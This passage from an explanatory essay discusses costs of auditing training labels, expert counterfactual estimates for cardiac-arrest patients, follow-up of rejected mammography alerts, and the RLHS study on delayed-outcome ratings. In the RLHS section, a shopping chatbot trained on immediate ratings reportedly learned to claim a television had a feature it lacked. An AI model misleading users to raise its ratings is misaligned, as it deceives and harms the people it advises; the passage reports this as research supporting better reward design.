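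An audit takes expert time. Wen and colleagues note that judgements from experts with no time limit are too expensive for large-scale training or testing. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) similarly notes that an answer key for judging the quality of decisions is often impractical to assemble. A few hundred audited cases can be enough to show that the training labels are bad but too few to replace them. Sühr and colleagues suggest that developers should at least train on decisions they have good reason to trust, though these will probably come from the easier cases.

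Experts can also be wrong, especially about what would have happened under a different decision. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' estimates of how cardiac arrest patients would have fared if treatment had continued. It evaluates models separately on patients whose outcome is certain and on those for whom there is only an expert's estimate. This keeps the estimates from being treated as known outcomes, but does not make them more accurate.

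A programme could learn more about whether rejected alerts were correct by following up a random sample of them. Sending 5% of the German programme's 1,156 rejected alerts to a consensus conference would have meant about 58 extra reviews. These reviews would have led to tests for some healthy women, but they would also have helped show what the radiologists had missed.

### Waiting for the outcome

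The reward can also depend on what happens later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with chatbots that advise shoppers. When the reward was a rating given straight after the conversation, ratings rose during training while the real value of the shoppers' choices fell. The chatbot learned, for example, to claim that a television had a feature it lacked.

The researchers then trained another version on ratings given after the rater had seen a simulated outcome, such as whether the product met the shopper's needs. A language model played the shoppers and raters during training, but 200 real people tested the results.

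| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the choice (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they found out what they had bought. A developer who collected only immediate ratings would have seen no reason to prefer the second chatbot.

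Liang and colleagues simulated the outcomes because letting real people suffer the consequences of bad advice would be costly and ethically difficult. Outcomes are easy to simulate in a shop, where a table lists what each product can do. A screening programme has no such table of which shadows on a mammogram are tumours. It has to wait for biopsies and, for the women it did not recall, up to two years for interval cancers to appear, by which time the developer may have replaced the agent.

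Outcomes also depend on luck. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* distinguishes good outcomes from good decisions. A radiologist who recalls a woman with a one in ten chance of cancer may be right to do so, even though the tests will find no cancer nine times out of ten. Averaging rewards over thousands of cases would even out the luck, but when outcomes arrive slowly, and only for some patients, collecting that many may take years.
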